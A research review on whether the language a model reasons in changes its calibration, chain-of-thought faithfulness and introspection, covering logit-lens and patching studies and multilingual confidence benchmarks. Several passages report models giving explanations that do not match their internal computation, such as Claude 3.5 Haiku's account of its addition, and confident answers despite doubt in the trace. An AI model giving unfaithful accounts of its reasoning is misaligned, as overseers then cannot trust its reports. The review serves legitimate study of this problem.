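# Whether the language a model reasons in changes its calibration and self-knowledge

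## What it means to reason in a language and to know what one knows

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each time computing a probability for every token that could come next. Many current models write out a chain of thought, also called a reasoning trace, before answering. The trace can be in a different language from the question, often English. Researchers have studied whether such models are as confident as they should be, whether the written reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer, and whether a model can report correctly on its own internal states. Most of that research used English alone, as Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues (2026) note for estimates of uncertainty in *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning*, and Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) note for tests of written reasoning in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual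 Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. It is therefore unclear how many of the findings hold for a model that reasons in Hindi or Swahili.

### Three languages in one task

*Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (Kang and Kim, 2026) includes a Swahili word problem given to gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Two sisters are driving home with 7 kittens from a shelter when their mother calls to say that the family's own cats have had litters. Patchy has three times as many kittens as the sisters adopted, and Trixie has 12, so the family now has 7 + 21 + 12 = 40 kittens. The model reasoned in English. It translated the question phrase by phrase, went back and forth between several readings, and wrote "But we need to decide which interpretation is correct". It then tripled Trixie's 12 instead of the 7 adopted kittens and got 55. Its final response gave the sum and the answer 55 without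 expressing any doubt.

Kang and Kim print that response in English. Someone who asks in Swahili would presumably want the answer in Swahili too, so the task would have a question language (Swahili), a reasoning language (English) and an answer language (Swahili). A user who sees only the answer never learns that the model was unsure what the question meant. Of 1,250 questions in ten languages, gpt-oss-20b got 157 wrong, and an automated judge attributed 92 of those errors to misreading the question. Across the four models that Kang and Kim checked, when a model misread a question, its trace often contained explicit doubt but its final response was confident.

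Many comparisons between languages change the language of the question, the reasoning and the answer together, for example from English to Swahili. If the model's confidence then matches its accuracy less well in Swahili, the model could have misread the question, made a mistake because it reasoned in Swahili, or used a Swahili word for "probably" that doesn't express the same degree of confidence as the English one. The comparison can't separate these causes. An experimenter who wants to isolate the effect of the reasoning language has to keep the question and answer languages fixed and vary only the language of the reasoning.

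Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Input Understanding*, came close to this with mathematics problems. They varied the question language and the reasoning language separately, testing all four combinations of English and another language. On problems of medium difficulty, Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, solved 53.6% when both were in English, 29.2% when only the question was in Swahili or Telugu, and 2.0% when only the reasoning was. A test entirely in Swahili would have combined the two losses, and a reader might well have attributed them to the language of the question.

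The 2.0% needs some care because many of the Swahili traces fell into repetition and never reached an answer. In a separate set of runs, accuracy on the Swahili traces rose from 4.8% to 35.2% when the experimenters detected such loops early and let the model start again. A good part of the lost accuracy therefore comes from these loops rather than from poor mathematics. The answers were also numbers, so the answer language hardly mattered, but it matters a great deal when an answer includes a phrase such as "I am fairly sure". *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which studies models that answer from documents supplied by a search step, controls for this by requiring every answer in German while the reasoning is in German, English or French.

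A model's reasoning language is the language of its visible text, but the model computes with numbers. Each token enters the model as a list of numbers and passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in the Llama 3 and Aya models that *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines. Every layer updates the list, and the list after layer $\ell$ is the hidden state $h_\ell$. After the last layer $L$, an output layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix $W$ with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one: $p = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_L)$. The model picks a token from $p$, appends it to the text and starts again, so a written step can influence everything after it. The hidden states may contain English even when the trace is in Swahili, and the English pivot hypothesis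 holds that they do.

### Two ways to set the reasoning language

The simplest way to make a model reason in a particular language is to ask it to. Zhao and colleagues added the instruction "Bitte denken Sie immer auf Deutsch" (please always think in German) to their German prompts. Alternatively, the experimenter can write the first words of the reasoning trace. Reasoning models enclose the trace between two special markers, and the experimenter inserts a prefix in the chosen language directly after the first. The same study's German prefix was "Auf Anfrage werde ich anfangen, auf Deutsch zu denken" (on request, I will begin to think in German). The model computes each new token from all the text so far, including the prefix, and German text mostly continues in German.

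Neither method forces the model to stay in the language, so experimenters also have to check the traces. Zhao and colleagues ran a language identifier over every sentence. Zhang and colleagues removed the formulas and tested the remaining text. Experimenters often combine the two methods, as in the four settings above, where the model received an instruction and a prefix, both in the reasoning language. The language of the instruction therefore changed along with the language of the reasoning, which is a small flaw in an otherwise clean design.

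A prefix also adds content to the trace. The Swahili prefix of Zhang and colleagues, "Nitaanza kufikiri kwa Kiswahili. Kwanza," means "I will start thinking in Swahili. First," and the last word sets up a series of steps. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) used translations of "Ok, let me think step by step". The study with German answers opened its traces with a sentence about going through "what I already know about the user's request". This difference may be harmless when a study measures accuracy, but it is less obviously harmless when the study measures confidence, because a trace that begins by reviewing what the model knows could well contain more expressions of doubt. The problem mostly goes away within one study, where the prefixes are translations of each other, but confidence figures from two studies with different prefixes are not directly comparable.

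### Calibration and how to score it

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) checked the technical reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures. Most of what is known about model calibration therefore comes from outside researchers.

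The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts $N$ answers into $M$ groups, or bins, by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 right, and it gives 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 24 right. Accuracy in the first group is 75%, a gap of 0.15 from the model's confidence. Accuracy in the second group is 60%, so there is no gap. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the answers gives an ECE of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. The result depends partly on where the experimenter sets the bin boundaries, which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider one of the measure's weaknesses.

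ECE doesn't measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. That property is called discrimination, and its usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one correct and one incorrect answer are drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with ties counting half. The model in the example gave 69 right and 31 wrong answers, which makes 2,139 possible pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 16 = 720 of them, and both answers have the same confidence in 1,059. The AUROC is (720 + 529.5) / 2,139, or about 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. About half the pairs here are ties, and ties are common in practice too, because models asked for a percentage tend to pick round numbers.

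A second model with the same 69 right answers could report 69% confidence every time. All its answers would fall into one bin with 69% accuracy, so its ECE would be exactly 0, a perfect calibration score. But every pair of right and wrong answers would be tied in confidence, so its AUROC would be 0.5, and its confidence scores would give no information about which answers are wrong. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) and *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) warn of this case and report AUROC alongside ECE for that reason.

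A third common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The table adds a corrected version of the first model, with 75% confidence where the original had 90%.

| Confidence given to the 100 answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on 60 answers, 60% on 40 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.222 |
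| 69% on all answers | 0 | 0.50 | 0.214 |
| 75% on the same 60 answers, 60% on 40 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.209 |

The corrected model has the best Brier score. The model that always says 69% comes second, ahead of the original, even though the original's confidence is somewhat lower on answers that are more likely to be wrong. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the score splits into separate parts for calibration, resolution (how far accuracy differs between confidence levels) and the uncertainty of the task itself. In the example, overconfidence worsens the original model's score by 0.0135, while resolution improves it by only 0.0054. These parts can't be determined from the Brier score alone.

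Accuracy usually differs between languages, which can change a model's expected calibration error (ECE) even when its self-knowledge stays the same. For example, if a model assigns 80% confidence to every answer and is right 80% of the time in English and 40% of the time in Swahili, its ECE is 0 in English and 0.40 in Swahili. Its AUROC is 0.5 in both languages, because its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones in either.

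### Where the confidence comes from

All these measures take a confidence value as given, and there are several places to get one. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared four of them on multiple-choice questions in seven languages:

- Token probability. The experimenter reads off the probabilities of the option letters A to D at the point where the answer goes, rescales them to add up to one, and takes the largest. For a free-form answer the average probability of the answer's tokens can stand in.
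- Agreement between samples. The model answers the same question ten times, and the confidence is the share of runs that gave the most common answer.
- A stated number. The prompt asks for a percentage along with the answer, such as "73%".
- Words. The model answers with a hedge such as "probably", and the experimenter converts the hedge into a probability. Terranova and colleagues based the conversion on ratings by crowdworkers, who gave a lower and an upper bound for each phrase, so that a hedge became a range and not a single point.

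Internal confidence includes token probabilities and estimates from hidden states. Stated confidence is a number or a hedge in the output. Agreement between samples fits neither category well because it describes behaviour over many runs. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that a model can be well calibrated by one signal and badly by another, so a claim that a model "is better calibrated in English" means little without knowing which signal it refers to.

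The three languages of a task also affect these signals in different ways. Hedges are written in the answer language. Token probability, if the experimenter measures it after a chain of thought, depends on what is already in the trace. Once the kitten trace contains "Thus answer: 55", the probability of 55 in the response is likely to be high, however much the model wavered ten lines earlier. Ten fresh runs, each with its own trace, are more likely to reveal the wavering because some of them may settle on a different reading of the question, but they take ten times as much compute.

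### Faithfulness and introspection

Faithfulness concerns where an answer came from, whereas calibration concerns whether it is right. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call a chain of thought faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors behind the answer and correctly describes how they worked together. It need not record every internal computation. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) similarly treats a trace as faithful if information from the prompt reaches the answer through the written reasoning, and unfaithful if the information bypasses that reasoning.

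Some tests, which Zhao and colleagues ran across languages, cut the trace short or insert an error into it, then check whether the answer changes. They measure whether the model relies on the trace, which is only part of faithfulness. If the answer never changes, the model probably did not rely on the trace. If the answer does change, the trace mattered, but it may still omit something else that influenced the answer, such as a hint in the prompt that pushed the model towards option C.

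Introspection is harder to define, and researchers disagree about what counts. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comşa and Shanahan proposed a lenient definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state of the model and that state helped cause the report. In their example, a model wrote a sentence and then correctly judged its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of tokens is. Song and colleagues objected in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) that this definition is too permissive, since it would count a person reading their own temperature off a thermometer as introspecting. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) recounts that a different model, shown only the prompt and the sentence, could infer the sampling temperature just as well,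 so the first model had no privileged access, meaning it had no information about itself that an outsider lacked.

Lindsey, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), sides with the stricter camp. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) sets out the four conditions that follow from Lindsey's definition. The report must be accurate. It must depend on the state it describes, so that changing the state would change the report. The state must influence the report inside the model, not through text the model has already written. And the model must represent the state as a state, rather than translate it directly into words. The last condition is the hardest to test. For comparisons between languages, a definition between the two camps is enough, under which a report is introspective if it depends on the model's own internal state and not only on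 general knowledge.

The practical test of privileged access is whether a model knows itself better than an outsider does, and the results so far are mixed. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own behaviour in hypothetical situations better than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. Lindsey would call this self-modelling and reserve the word introspection for access to current internal states. The overview contrasts Binder's result with a grammar experiment, in which models' judgements about sentences matched their own internal probabilities no better than those of other models.

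Calibration, faithfulness and introspection can each be present without the others. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers traced the way Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. Part of the computation worked like a lookup table, with a component for adding something near 36 to something near 60. When the model was asked how it had found the answer, its explanation was the schoolbook method of adding the digits and carrying the one. A model that gives 95 with full confidence is perfectly calibrated on this problem, even though its explanation of how it got the answer is wrong.

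Conversely, a faithful trace can come with bad calibration. A model may follow its written steps exactly but misread the question in the first one, then give its answer with 95% confidence. Good calibration can also come from outside knowledge alone. A model may say 40% on every Swahili question because its training text included reports that language models do badly in Swahili. That figure may be close to its actual accuracy, but another model trained on the same text could have given the same figure.

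## Whether models work in English internally

Making a model reason in Swahili changes the text it writes, but may change its hidden states much less. If those states stay close to English regardless of the trace's language, a Swahili trace and an English trace could be two wordings of nearly the same computation, and English findings about calibration or faithfulness would be more likely to apply to other languages. If each language has its own internal process, researchers have to repeat every test in every language. Most of the evidence comes from the logit lens, a method the blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020.

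### English words in the middle layers

A model normally applies its output layer only to the last hidden state, $h_L$. The states after earlier layers are lists of the same length, so an experimenter can apply the output layer to them as well. The logit lens does this in four steps:

1. Run a prompt through the model and save the hidden state $h_\ell$ of the last token after every layer.
2. Rescale each saved state in the way the model rescales its final one.
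3. Multiply the result by the output matrix $W$ and apply the softmax: $p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(W\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell))$.
4. Compare the probabilities of particular words from layer to layer.

The distribution $p_\ell$ is the prediction the model would make if all the layers after $\ell$ added nothing.

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) uses the lens to examine which language Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta, works in internally. Llama-2's training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. One prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives "fleur" (flower) and leaves the translation blank. The last layer ranks the correct Chinese word, 花, highest. The middle layers favour "flower", although the prompt contains no English.

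Many tokens belong to several languages, so the experimenters chose 139 Chinese words that are a single token in Llama-2's vocabulary and have a single-token English translation. The three tasks were translating a word into Chinese, repeating a Chinese word, and filling in the missing word in a Chinese sentence. In the translation and fill-in tasks, neither the Chinese word nor its English counterpart had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability then rose sharply around the middle and declined, while the Chinese word's grew slowly and overtook it in the last five layers. The 7B, 13B and 70B models all showed this order, as did German, French and Russian versions of the tasks.

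The repetition task was a partial exception, because the probability of the Chinese word rose alongside that of the English one. Wendler and colleagues suspect that the model's vocabulary is the reason. All of their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 13% of the Russian ones, and the detour through English seems weaker when a word has its own token.

It would be easy to conclude that Llama-2 translates the prompt into English, works on it there and translates the result back. Wendler and colleagues don't draw that conclusion, because the lens uses only part of each hidden state. Any component at right angles to all the rows of $W$ has no effect on $p_\ell$, though later layers can still use it. To see how much of a state bears on the next word, they defined its token energy. With $w_t$ for the row of $W$ that belongs to token $t$, and $v$ for the size of the vocabulary,

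$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\sum_{t}\cos^2(h, w_t)}{\frac{1}{v^2}\sum_{t,t'}\cos^2(w_t, w_{t'})}$$

The numerator measures how closely the state lines up with the vocabulary, and the denominator measures how closely tokens line up with each other. In the 70B model, the energy was about 20% in layers 41 to 70, where English dominated. It rose to 30% in the last ten layers, as Chinese replaced English as the dominant language.

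While the lens showed English, most of the hidden state pointed in directions that hardly affect the next word. Wendler and colleagues interpret the middle layers as a "concept space", in which the model represents the idea of a flower along with the context and the language it must answer in. On this account, the idea lies closer to "flower" than to 花 because the model saw much more English in training, and English is a pivot for meaning without the model translating into English words. This matters for reading a trace because literal translation would lose any distinction that English has no word for, whereas a concept space that leans towards English could keep it.

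### Which words pass through English

Single-word answers are a narrow test. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) had four newer models write whole sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. For each word a model wrote, they checked whether the lens had shown its English equivalent in an earlier layer. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" before "eau", "lac" and "soleil", but no English equivalent before "du" or "le". More generally, nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but in Llama and Aya-23-35B, a model from Cohere, prepositions and articles rarely did.

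The models differed a good deal in how often this happened, as the figures for Mandarin show.

| Model | Main training languages | Share of Mandarin words that passed through English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27b | 1 | 0.71 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 0.55 |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 0.41 |

Schut and colleagues offer two explanations, the mix of training languages and the size of the model. Size fits poorly, since Aya-23-35B is half as large as Llama-3.1-70B and goes through English less. The training mix fits better, and *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) offers some support, recounting that LLM-jp and Swallow, a version of Llama-2 adapted to Japanese, default to Japanese internally. Models may pivot through whichever language dominated their training, rather than through English in particular.

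The lens only allows observation, so Schut and colleagues also intervened on the hidden states. A steering vector is a direction in the space of hidden states that represents a topic, for example the difference between the states for "love" and "hate". Adding it during generation, $h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \gamma v_\ell$, pushes the text towards that topic, and $\gamma$ sets the strength. The researchers built vectors for the same topics from sentences in each language and counted how often the model then used the intended word without the text becoming repetitive or nonsensical. English vectors generally worked best, even compared with vectors from the output language when the prompt and output were not in English.

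Schut and colleagues argue from the steering result that the models' concept space is English-centred, since vectors from all languages should work equally well in a neutral space. But a model has seen far more English than Dutch, so English sentences may give a cleaner estimate of a direction that all the languages share. The vectors for the same topic were fairly similar across languages, though each also contained a language-specific component. The result shows that English vectors steer the model best, which is somewhat weaker than showing that its concepts are English.

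### The case for language-neutral concepts

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, looked for concepts that belong to no language. The authors include all four from the original Llama-2 study. Their method, activation patching, runs a model on two prompts, copies a hidden state from one run into the other, and observes how the output changes. One prompt asked Llama-2-7B to translate "book" from German to Italian, and the other asked for "lemon" from French to Chinese. The experimenters copied the state of the last token from the first run into the second, one layer at a time:

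- In the early layers the copy made no difference, and the model still produced "lemon" in Chinese.
- From about layer 12 it produced "lemon" in Italian.
- From about layer 16 it produced "book" in Italian.

The model determined the output language before the concept, and for a few layers the experimenters could change the language alone. Two explanations remained. The model might represent the concept separately from the language, or it might have separate representations of the German "book" and the French "book", each leading to the answer by a different route. To decide between them, Dumas and colleagues averaged the hidden states for "book" over several prompts with different input and output languages, none of them English. If a state is the sum of a concept part and a language part, $z_C + z_{\text{lang}}$, the average keeps $z_C$ and mixes only the language parts. If the model doesn't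 represent the two separately, the average should be an unusable mixture.

When given the averaged state for "book", the model translated it into Chinese with a higher probability than when given a single state. The same held for Llama-2-70B, Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen 1.5 and Aya-23-8B. The model also defined averaged concepts about as well as, or better than, when it was given the word in the ordinary way. These were simple, picturable nouns, and a word such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, might behave differently.

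This is good evidence against separate concepts for each language. It is much weaker evidence about an English lean, because averaging would also succeed if the model turned every input into the same English-like representation. Dumas and colleagues present their result as consistent with the concept space found earlier. Their real disagreement with Schut and colleagues is over whether the shared space is centred on English or only lies nearer to English words.

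A more direct challenge comes from Shani and Basirat (2025), in *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models*, who avoided the output layer altogether. They collected hidden states for 100 parallel sentences in each of nine languages and described each language's states at each layer by a Gaussian distribution, a cloud with a centre and a spread. For any hidden state $h$, this gives a probability $P(T \mid h)$ that it belongs to language $T$. The average over the $n$ tokens of a text in another language $S$ measures how far $T$ dominates $S$:

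$$\hat P(T \mid S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} P(T \mid h_j)$$

If English were a pivot, its score should stand out in the middle layers. It was about 0.10, close to the other languages' scores, and Hindi scored somewhat higher, which Shani and Basirat could not explain. They read the scores as each language dominating only a tenth of the others' tokens. But a state that favoured none of the nine languages would give each 0.11, so the scores fit a middle region that hardly distinguishes between languages, which suits the neutral view even better. The mixing was incomplete, since a token's most likely language was still most often its own.

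The two models in this study, mGPT and BLOOM, are small, with under two billion parameters, and only about 30% of BLOOM's training text was English. A weak English pivot in these models is compatible with a strong one in Llama-2. The overlap also varies between languages within one model. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) found that in Llama 3 8B, hidden states from different languages converge on an English-centred space towards the middle layers, but those from Japanese and Korean never fully join it.

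Models seem to share representations of grammar across languages too. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that the directions controlling a construction such as subject–verb agreement in one language can also control it in others. This may be why the lens shows no English precursor for function words, since a model can use a general representation of agreement without favouring an English word.

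### What the lens can mislead about

The output layer is trained to decode final hidden states. Applying it to layer 20 assumes that the states there have the same format, and often they do not. Shani and Basirat cite earlier work in which the lens gave no meaningful results on BLOOM and the top prediction was often the input token. One remedy is the tuned lens, which trains a small correction for each layer so that its prediction matches the model's final one. Wendler and colleagues deliberately avoided it because the final prediction in their tasks is Chinese, and a lens trained to match that prediction could erase the English they were looking for.

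*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied the raw lens, the tuned lens and the Gaussian method to the same hidden states and got a different result from each. On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the raw lens gave English the most weight, while the tuned lens and the Gaussian method favoured the language of the question. The disagreement was largest for models of middling multilingual ability, such as Llama-3.1. The raw lens did show the familiar ordering of models. Llama-2 kept a high probability on English words even when translating between two other languages, Aya-23 a lower one, and the more multilingual Apertus-8B a lower one still.

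Nobody knows a model's true internal language, if it has one, so there is no way to determine which method is right. The raw lens measures how easily an English word can be read out of a state, while the Gaussian method measures which language's states it resembles. A state can resemble Turkish states and still decode to an English word, in which case the model is working in English according to the raw lens but not according to the Gaussian method.

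Interventions avoid some of this because they measure how a hidden state affects the output. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, took passages that a model translates well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, but badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They copied the hidden state of the last prompt token from the successful run into the failing one. As a control, they also copied states from runs on unrelated sentences, which could carry a signal about the output language but not the right content.

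In Gemma-3-4b, copying in a state at layer 16 switched most outputs to English, and a state from an unrelated sentence worked just as well as one from the right sentence. At layer 17, the right sentence began to do better. The change was clearer in a reading test with four options per question, where accuracy with a state from the same question rose from 0.22 at layer 16 to 0.71 at layer 17, while states from other questions left it near chance. Signals for a particular non-English target language mostly took effect only several layers later, and hardly at all for closely related languages such as Norwegian and Swedish. Two other models went through the same stages in the same order.

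| Model | Layers | Switch to English | Content | Specific target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

Qian and Scherrer call the early signal an English default, which goes slightly beyond what they tested, since they took the signal from runs that had been asked for English. The test establishes that this signal contains no content and that a model can act on it earlier than on the signal for most other languages. Some of the English that the lens finds in middle layers may therefore be a provisional choice of output language rather than a thought in English. The experiment changed only one token position at a time and used models without chat or reasoning training, so the signal could well be elsewhere in a long reasoning trace.

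*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines a method that removes the language-specific part of a model's hidden states to improve multilingual reasoning. It warns that such an edit can raise accuracy simply by moving the output into English or Chinese. The edit with the highest accuracy did worse when the task also required the right output language. An accuracy gain from this kind of edit is therefore poor evidence for language-neutral reasoning unless the output stays in the same language.

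Models can also use English visibly, in the text they write. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) studied agents, models that use tools over many steps, and found that they translate a task into English, plan in English and then answer. When the experimenters removed the translation tool and compared runs of equal length, the agents' behaviour became less consistent across languages, most of all in the models that had used the tool most. Two models almost never complied with a direct instruction to reason in the language of the task. A model could write its reasoning in English without relying on English in its hidden states, or the reverse.

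### Answers formed before they are written

Unlike these experiments, *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined models in the middle of a long chain of thought, in 11 languages. It used three models of different sizes that DeepSeek had trained to reason by imitating its larger model R1. The problems were 250 grade-school maths questions and 60 much harder ones from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition. A language prefix kept each chain of thought in the language of its question.

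The experimenters let the model write a full trace, cut it after a given share of its sentences, closed the reasoning section and asked for the number at once. If the answer is already right after 20% of the trace, the model may have worked it out internally. It may also have copied it, because some traces state the answer early and then go on checking. Liu and colleagues therefore defined a latent reasoning score that discounts such cases:

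$$\mathrm{LRS} = \int_0^1 a(r)\,\bigl(1 - g(r)\bigr)\,dr$$

Here $r$ is the share of the trace that remains, $a(r)$ is the accuracy at that point, and $g(r)$ is the fraction of the correct answers that already appear in the visible text. Suppose the model gets 60% of the problems right halfway through the trace, and the answer is already in the visible text for a third of those. That point contributes 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4. The score is the average of these contributions over the whole trace. The table also gives the average accuracy without this adjustment.

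| Model and test | Measure | English | German | Thai | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, grade-school | Average accuracy | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 7B, grade-school | Latent reasoning score | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 32B, grade-school | Average accuracy | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| 32B, grade-school | Latent reasoning score | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 7B, competition | Latent reasoning score | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

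Liu and colleagues conclude that latent reasoning is strong in languages with plenty of training text and weak in the others, where the model relies more on its written steps. The difference in strength is clear from the scores, but greater reliance on written steps doesn't follow from them. The score can never exceed the average accuracy, and the 7B model is seldom right in Swahili at any point in the trace. Dividing the score by the average accuracy gives 0.73 for English and 0.80 for Swahili, so when the model was right in Swahili, the answer was at least as likely to be missing from the visible text as in English.

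The score also includes more than purely internal work. For example, a trace that has reached "7 + 21 + 12" does not contain the answer 40, but the model only has to add the numbers. In several high-resource languages, about a fifth of the grade-school answers were right with no trace at all, and these clearly involved only internal work. Accuracy then rose steadily as more of the trace became visible. Liu and colleagues write that the trace mainly brings out an answer the model has already computed. That may be true of this fifth, but the written steps evidently helped with many of the other problems. They were close to indispensable in competition maths, where the 7B model's English score fell from 0.38 to 0.03.

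Some of the instant answers could be memorised from a well-known test. To check, the experimenters changed one number in each question that the model had solved without a trace. The 7B model still gave the old answer for 31% of the English questions and 52% of the Swahili ones when allowed ten attempts without a trace. About a tenth of the edits left the correct answer unchanged, so these figures somewhat overstate memorisation. Even so, memorisation probably accounts for a larger share of the few early successes in Swahili than of those in English.

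The pattern also depends on training. Nemotron-32B, a model trained with reinforcement learning, often wrote the right answer within the first fifth of its trace and then kept reflecting. Its average accuracy on the English grade-school problems was 0.88, but its latent reasoning score was only 0.11, below its 0.18 in Swahili. The score was low because the model wrote the answer early, not because it needed the whole trace to find it.

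Liu and colleagues then used the logit lens on the three DeepSeek models to track how highly each layer ranked the first token of the correct answer. The answers are numbers and are the same in every language, so the lens's bias toward English words matters less here than in the earlier studies. Within each model, the rank changed from layer to layer in much the same way in all 11 languages, even when accuracy differed greatly between them.

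They also compared hidden states directly. For each problem, they took the state at the end of the shortened trace and computed, at each layer, its cosine similarity to the matching state from the English version. A value of 1 means the two states point in the same direction. States were closest to the English ones for languages with plenty of training text, including Chinese and Russian, which use other scripts. Those for Japanese and Telugu were further away.

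The states might be similar only because both runs had reached the same correct number, so the experimenters separated solved from unsolved problems. German stayed close to English in both cases. Thai was closer to English when the model was right. Swahili was fairly distant from English whether or not the model was right, and relatively closer to the other languages. Liu and colleagues describe this as a shared pathway centred on English. The German result fits that description well, but Swahili seems to follow the pathway only loosely. Nobody has yet shown by intervention that any of these models need the English-like states to reach their answers.

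### Reading a trace in another language

If a model's hidden states are similar when it reasons in German and in English, a tool that uses those states, such as a probe that estimates confidence from the middle layers, has a fair chance of transferring from English to German. The chance is smaller for Swahili. If the model uses an English-like pathway, readers also have some reason not to judge its computation by its prose. A clumsy step in Telugu may arise late, when the model turns a concept into a Telugu word, even if the earlier computation went well.

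Even if a model works in English internally, its written reasoning would not necessarily be a translation of reasoning it had already finished in English. Qwen3-4B lost almost all of its accuracy on medium-difficulty problems when only its reasoning was switched from English to Swahili, whereas translating finished reasoning should have reduced accuracy only slightly. A bad Swahili sentence can damage all the reasoning after it, even if the internal states that produced it resemble English.

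A non-English trace can be faithful even if the model uses an English-like pathway, because a trace can give the factors that led to the answer in any language. Even English explanations can fail to match the hidden states, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's did when it explained its addition. The more serious difficulty is that a model can reach an answer before the trace states it, which Liu and colleagues found on easy problems in both English and Swahili.

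## Confidence measured in more than a hundred languages

Early studies found that a model's confidence was more reliable in some languages than in others, which may be surprising if the model uses much the same hidden states for several languages. *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models* (Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues, 2022) trained two older models, mBERT and XLM-R, on English examples of four classification tasks and tested them in other languages. When XLM-R judged whether one sentence follows from another, its ECE was 7.3% in English, 13.3% on average elsewhere and 19.1% in Swahili. The error was generally larger for languages with less training text and for those whose grammar differs more from English. *MLINGCONF* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of measuring confidence in five languages. GPT-3.5's average ECE was 23.0% in English and 41.1%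 in Thai, but its AUROC was about the same in all five. On questions about a particular culture, Llama-3.1 tended to do best in that culture's language.

### Eight models and two tests

Zhou and colleagues extended the comparison to eight model families and more than 100 languages. The models have 7 to 14 billion parameters, and "Llama 3" here means the 8B instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1. The researchers used two human-translated tests with four options per question. MMMLU has exam questions in 15 languages, from which they sampled 1,000 per language. Belebele tests reading comprehension in 122 language variants, with 400 questions each. Eight solved examples in the same language preceded each question.

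The models picked an option letter without writing any reasoning, so these results concern only the language of the question and examples. Zhou and colleagues rescale the four letters' probabilities to add up to one and define confidence as the largest of them.

The table gives the MMMLU results in percent. "Elsewhere" is the average over the 14 languages other than English.

| Model | ECE, English | ECE, elsewhere | AUROC, English | AUROC, elsewhere |
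|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 4.6 | 23.1 | 80.4 | 64.1 |
| DeepSeek | 9.1 | 26.2 | 66.2 | 57.1 |
| Mistral | 23.9 | 34.2 | 73.8 | 63.7 |
| Phi | 20.5 | 27.1 | 71.1 | 57.4 |
| Aya | 20.7 | 26.8 | 74.7 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.8 | 21.2 | 78.2 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3 | 12.1 | 13.7 | 82.3 | 73.4 |
| Olmo3 | 28.7 | 27.2 | 64.7 | 56.4 |

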